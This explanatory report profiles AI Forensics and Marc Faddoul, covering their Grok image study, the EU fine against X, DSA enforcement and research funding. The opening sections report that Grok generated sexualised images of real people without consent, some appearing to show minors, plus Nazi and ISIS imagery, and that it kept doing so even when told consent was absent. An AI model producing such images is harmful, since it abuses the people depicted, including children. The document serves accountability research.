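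Paul Bouchaud, a computational researcher at AI Forensics, did the research and wrote the report. On 2 January 2026, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated at the request of about 8,500 users, all dating from 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud did not filter the collection by content. Bouchaud then used a Google AI model to classify whether each image showed a person, that person's apparent age and gender, whether they wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a known public figure. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions for gender and clothing.

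Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, reported these results:

| What the images showed | Result |
|---|---|
| People in minimal clothing | 53% of all images |
| Women, among the images with minimal clothing | 81% |
| People who appeared to be 18 or younger | 2% of all images |
| Public figures | 6% of all images |

The 2% figure includes fully clothed children and teenagers. Bouchaud reviewed those images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal or transparent clothing, some of them very young. The investigation also turned up Nazi imagery and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS.

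The study did not measure consent directly. In 97.5% of the replies that tagged Grok, the user was responding to someone else's post, which suggests people were often altering other people's photos. But that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and roughly a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from later that month, nonetheless describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images.

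The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 65% of its own sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million such images out of 4.6 million. Its category differed from Bouchaud's "minimal attire", so the two percentages need not match, but both studies found that producing such images was a main use of the image tool.

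The problem was already known when Bouchaud's report for AI Forensics came out. French authorities had opened an investigation three days earlier, on 2 January, after complaints from two members of parliament. The report added a measurement of the problem at a time when the public mostly had individual examples.

### X's response

X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. AI Forensics objected in its brief that X was charging for the feature instead of removing it. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. On 15 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from creating intimate images of people. Politis' *'X' Rated* reports that the new restriction covered all users, including subscribers, and that X said it had removed sexualised images of children and banned the users who had made them.

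AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X again on 13 and 14 January, and fewer than 10% showed people in minimal clothing. The organisation saw this as a sign of new safeguards. The loss of free users may also have contributed, since it changed who was asking for images.

The improvement did not extend to Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations there and reported on the findings with Wired. Most of the material was far more explicit than anything it had found on X, and some appeared to show minors. The organisation passed those cases to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that reports illegal content under the DSA. It also pointed out in its brief that the DSA covered X but not Grok's website and app, so pressure on X could leave the same capability available elsewhere.

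### What regulators have done since

In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal case, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), to decide whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

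The British media regulator Ofcom had opened its own case on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law. It dropped the part about children's access to pornography because X had changed its age checks, which Ofcom is still monitoring. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users told it that the people had not consented.

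Neither case had produced a final decision by early December 2026. Suzanne Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), she argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the DSA already required X to assess it. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than enforcing the old ones, and warns that if the Commission can't act where the content is so clearly illegal, it will struggle with disinformation and addictive design.

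## What does he argue in public, and who listens?

Faddoul also tells lawmakers, regulators and journalists how he thinks they should use evidence like this. His best-documented appearance was on 13 March 2023, when he testified under oath at the first of 19 hearings in the French Senate's inquiry into TikTok.

According to the transcript in the French Senate's *La tactique TikTok*, he questioned the inquiry's focus on a single app. He said TikTok differed little from its American rivals in design and data collection, and that it promoted provocative videos because keeping people watching made money. He wanted the same transparency rules for every platform. He saw more signs of deliberate political manipulation on Twitter since Elon Musk bought it than on TikTok.

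He did take TikTok's Chinese ownership seriously. He cited leaked documents showing that the company had once told moderators to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and he did not expect it to stay impartial if China invaded Taiwan. That is also the best argument against treating all platforms alike, since common rules would not remove Beijing's hold over TikTok. In its summary of the inquiry's final report, the French Senate stresses that TikTok still needed technology, patents and engineers from the Beijing branch of its parent company, ByteDance.

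Faddoul told senators that social media seemed to give people more varied information than a single partisan television channel would, and that the danger of radicalisation was concentrated among a small number of vulnerable users. Recommendations might draw these users into a community, he said, but private messages and encrypted apps such as Telegram kept them there. The later studies of YouTube viewers broadly fit this account.

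He also repeated his point about YouTube, that a platform becomes an editor when it chooses what to promote. The inquiry's rapporteur, Claude Malhuret, had tried to write this into French law, but the National Assembly rejected the idea. Making platforms liable for posts, as newspapers are for their articles, could push them to delete too much. Faddoul told the senators that this had happened in Germany, where a 2017 law gave platforms very little time to remove illegal posts.

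His most ambitious proposal was interoperability, which would require platforms to let other organisations' recommender systems run on their services. Users could then pick one that served their interests instead of one designed to keep them on the site. He said Twitter had explored the idea through its Blue Sky project, but he expected platforms to exploit the technical difficulties and lobby against it as impossible. Demand is another problem, and his own YouChoose tool never reached the general public.

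### Advisory roles and talks

Faddoul has testified to the European Parliament and worked for the Commission and Arcom. According to IMS Luxembourg's biography, he has also advised France's Digital Council and the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the future of news and information. The consultation began in October 2023 with 52 members and five working groups, according to a French National Assembly record. The biography does not date or describe his advice, so it is evidence that officials consulted him but not that they did what he suggested.

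Faddoul told Ströbele Romero in 2026 that AI Forensics often starts its own investigations and takes the results to regulators. On Grok, it was also working with authorities in Australia, the UK and California. The organisation takes part in formal complaints too. In July 2025 Faddoul reposted on Bluesky an announcement of a joint civil society complaint that X was breaking the DSA's ban on using sensitive data, such as a user's religion or sexuality, to target advertisements.

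In 2023 Faddoul spoke at Nordic Media Days, a Norwegian media conference, about which decisions people should leave to artificial intelligence and when they should object. The programme entry, *AI Forensics* (2023), describes YouChoose as the start of a platform where users could choose among accountable algorithms. It also says he "uncovered" TikTok's biased filter bubbles, though he had called the evidence for them anecdotal.

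### Chatbots as gatekeepers

In the press, Faddoul tends to explain a system's influence before discussing any single scandal. He told the Mozilla Foundation that AI systems had grown by "stacking up on layers of opaque algorithms". In the longer interview with Ströbele Romero, he said that recommender systems were still largely the most influential algorithms shaping what people learn, but that chatbots were becoming "the new gatekeepers of online content".

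The idea extends what he had told senators about Google's search results and TikTok's feed. A chatbot can narrow the choice further by replacing a list of sources with one answer. If that answer is wrong, as some of Copilot's were in the election audit, the user may never open a page that would correct it.

But people usually go to a chatbot with a question, whereas a feed picks the subject for them. They can also ask follow-up questions or check the answer elsewhere. Audits of chatbot answers can establish how often a system makes mistakes, but measuring its power over opinion would require studying what users believe and do afterwards.

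In the interview and the Senate testimony, Faddoul raises concerns about present harms such as disinformation and sexual abuse images. He does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI in either.

### The fine against X

The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X on 5 December 2025 was the first under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three breaches:

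- **Blue checkmarks:** X sold "verified" status to subscribers without properly confirming who they were, while keeping the symbol that Twitter had used for confirmed identities.
- **Advertising archive:** X's public record of advertisements was hard to search and incomplete.
- **Research access:** X put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers entitled to public data.

The part of the decision about advertising mentions AI Forensics. In April 2024, Paul Bouchaud, Faddoul and Raye Buse Çetin published *No Embargo in Sight*, a report on pro-Russian propaganda in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission used it as an example of research that X's archive would not allow, because users had to name an advertiser to search the archive and so could not discover campaigns run by unknown accounts. According to the decision, a researcher also wrote to X on behalf of AI Forensics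 in April 2024 about an error that blocked automated access to the archive, and got no reply.

Bouchaud provided more direct evidence in another study, for the Paris complex systems institute ISC-PIF. Of 250 randomly sampled advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France, Bouchaud found only 58% in the archive. X replied that the sample was very small, covered one country and dated from the law's first months.

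Faddoul called his organisation "a pivotal actor in building this case". The decision suggests a more modest role, at least in the advertising findings. Those findings also draw on a comparison of advertising archives by Mozilla and the research group CheckFirst, interviews with other experts, and the Commission's own trials, which it ranked as the most important evidence.

### Does the Commission need outside investigators?

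Faddoul says the authorities mainly lack expertise, and he doubts that hiring more people would fix this. In his view, public institutions do not attract people with the right skills and are not good at adversarial data collection. He told Ströbele Romero that he was sometimes shocked by "how much falls onto civil society". EU DisinfoLab's *Unfolding the European Commission’s first decision against X* similarly describes civil society as crucial to providing evidence in DSA cases.

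The strongest counterargument comes from the X case, in which the Commission's technical staff worked out, without an outside group's help, why every search of the archive took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when it found nothing. The user's browser had to check exactly 100 times, two seconds apart, whether the report was ready. When the testers sent the 100 requests quickly, the report arrived within seconds. This was the kind of technical work that Faddoul thinks institutions find hard.

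It was also a relatively easy case. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that the Commission called the breaches "self-explanatory", and suggests that proving that TikTok's feed is addictive, for example, may need other tools. Faddoul's argument is more convincing for such cases, because investigators would have to record what a feed shows to many kinds of user over time. But relying on outsiders also has a drawback, as X complained that the Commission's case on the archive rested on the same two researchers' opinions. The Commission's own tests largely resolve that objection here, but they might not in a case where only a few outside specialists can collect the data.

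### How his name came out

Faddoul said AI Forensics had no idea when the Commission would publish the results of the case. He told Ströbele Romero that the Commission had to give X the file, that the US Department of Justice requested it from X, and that the department then leaked "the whole investigative file with our names in it, unredacted".

Other sources contradict parts of this account. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*, report that the House Judiciary Committee, a Republican-majority committee of Congress, obtained the decision by subpoena and published it. MLex's *Reasons for EU’s €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026) also names the committee and dates the release to Wednesday 28 January. The committee published the 183-page decision, which cites the evidence, but not the full investigative file.

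Faddoul's name appears in the decision, in a footnote listing *No Embargo in Sight* and its authors. The footnote tied him by name to a fine that Musk and his allies in Washington were attacking, though he had already signed the report publicly in 2024.

The committee published much more on 3 February, in a report accusing the EU of censorship. BCSDN's *Privacy concerns after US report exposes EU officials and NGO staff* describes thousands of emails in which the names of officials and NGO staff were visible but those of technology company employees were blacked out. Faddoul may have conflated the two releases when he spoke of an unredacted file.

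He had reason to fear retaliation. After the fine, Musk threatened a response "against the individuals who took this action against me". Two weeks later, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on former European commissioner Thierry Breton and four disinformation researchers, Jahangir and Hendrix report.

The Commission's secrecy also drew criticism. Alexandre Alaphilippe, the director of EU DisinfoLab, had asked for the decision three weeks before the committee released it. The Commission replied that it first had to protect confidential information, including that of third parties. Faddoul complained about having no control or warning, but when the interviewer suggested demanding greater transparency, he said it was safer for his team not to know the details of cases.

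The Commission eventually published a 181-page version of its decision to fine X, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. On 20 May 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was considering a complaint to data protection regulators about the exposure of its staff, according to MLex's *European Commission considers privacy complaint against US House anti-DSA report* (2026). The wider dispute with X continued after the fine, with the Grok case still open in early December 2026.

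### Is the law a form of censorship?

Faddoul calls the charge that the EU's fine against X censors American speech "complete nonsense". House Republicans said the EU had fined X for "defending free speech" (Brussels Signal, *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine*, 2026). In posts quoted in Salcedo's *EU’s Fine Against X Criticized by House Judiciary Republicans* (2026), they said X's offence was to have "innovated its blue checkmark system" and resisted "misinformation pseudoscientists". Musk has likewise dismissed the outcry over Grok's images as an excuse for censorship.

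The decision supports him on the fine itself. It penalises X for misleading users about verified accounts and for withholding information about advertisements and public posts, not for failing to delete lawful speech.

The House Judiciary Committee makes a broader accusation in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), which says the Commission used more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 to press platforms into changing their moderation rules worldwide. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* replies that the law does not require worldwide changes and that companies can apply separate rules in Europe, but it acknowledges that most global companies currently use one policy everywhere. A change made to satisfy EU officials could therefore affect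 Americans even if no official ordered it.

Faddoul values the DSA because its concept of "systemic risk" is flexible enough to cover elections, mental health and gender-based violence. That flexibility helps regulators deal with new products such as Grok, but it also gives officials more discretion, which worries people who fear political pressure on speech.

### Politics and enforcement

Faddoul wants the Commission to apply the DSA without weighing each decision against relations with Washington. He argues that delaying a case for diplomatic reasons contradicts European leaders' claim that their laws are not negotiable, and shows platforms and hostile politicians that pressure works. He had told the French senators that the quality of moderation nearly always depends on how hard regulators push, because moderation costs money and brings in little revenue.

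He also thinks politics affects which cases are chosen. Intimate images shared without consent, child abuse material and age checks get attention because action on them has support across parties and on both sides of the Atlantic. Climate disinformation, he says, has become a lower priority.

A defender of the Commission could answer that no regulator can pursue everything at once, and that starting with harms almost everyone condemns builds support for a new law. The Commission also has to consider how American retaliation would hurt Europeans. These are good reasons to take some cases first, but weaker reasons to hold back a finished decision.

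The X fine does not prove that the Commission gave way. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the amount lower than expected, while House Republicans put the fine at nearly 6% of X's global revenue, close to the DSA's maximum. Both descriptions can be accurate because the Commission did not base the fine on the revenue of Musk's businesses as a whole. The Commission also opened the Grok case less than two months later, despite the American reaction.

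### Legal protection and money

Faddoul's clearest request is for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people from legal action over public-interest research. He told Ströbele Romero that AI Forensics currently bears all the legal risk and that the Commission does not help "in any way". He also wants European institutions to support researchers when foreign actors attack them for helping to enforce European law.

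The dispute with X shows why the existing right to data may not be enough. Fabbri reports that X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications by May 2024 and that its terms banned scraping, a method the Commission considered necessary for studying X's recommender system. X argued that it had legitimate reasons to prevent indiscriminate scraping and that the DSA allowed this. The Commission treated the ban as part of X's breach of the DSA, but a researcher who scrapes a platform still risks being sued, even if later vindicated.

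A safe harbour would need limits, because scraping can collect people's personal information without their consent, and a company or government could pose as a public-interest researcher. Faddoul did not say in the interview who would qualify or what privacy conditions they would have to meet. He also asks for institutional support, because a European law could not stop harassment or a US visa ban.

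Faddoul wants the EU to offer shorter, more flexible grants than its three-year projects, and he sees the negotiations over its next long-term budget as the chance to get them. He cites age verification as an example of how quickly priorities change, since it was a big priority in 2026 but not two years earlier.

Longer grants do let a small organisation keep skilled staff and spend less time applying for money, and large partnerships can share equipment and expertise. Short grants could also make researchers follow the political agenda more closely, which is awkward given Faddoul's objection to politics setting the DSA's priorities. Stable core funding that AI Forensics could spend on whatever problem came up would give him the flexibility he needs with less of that risk.
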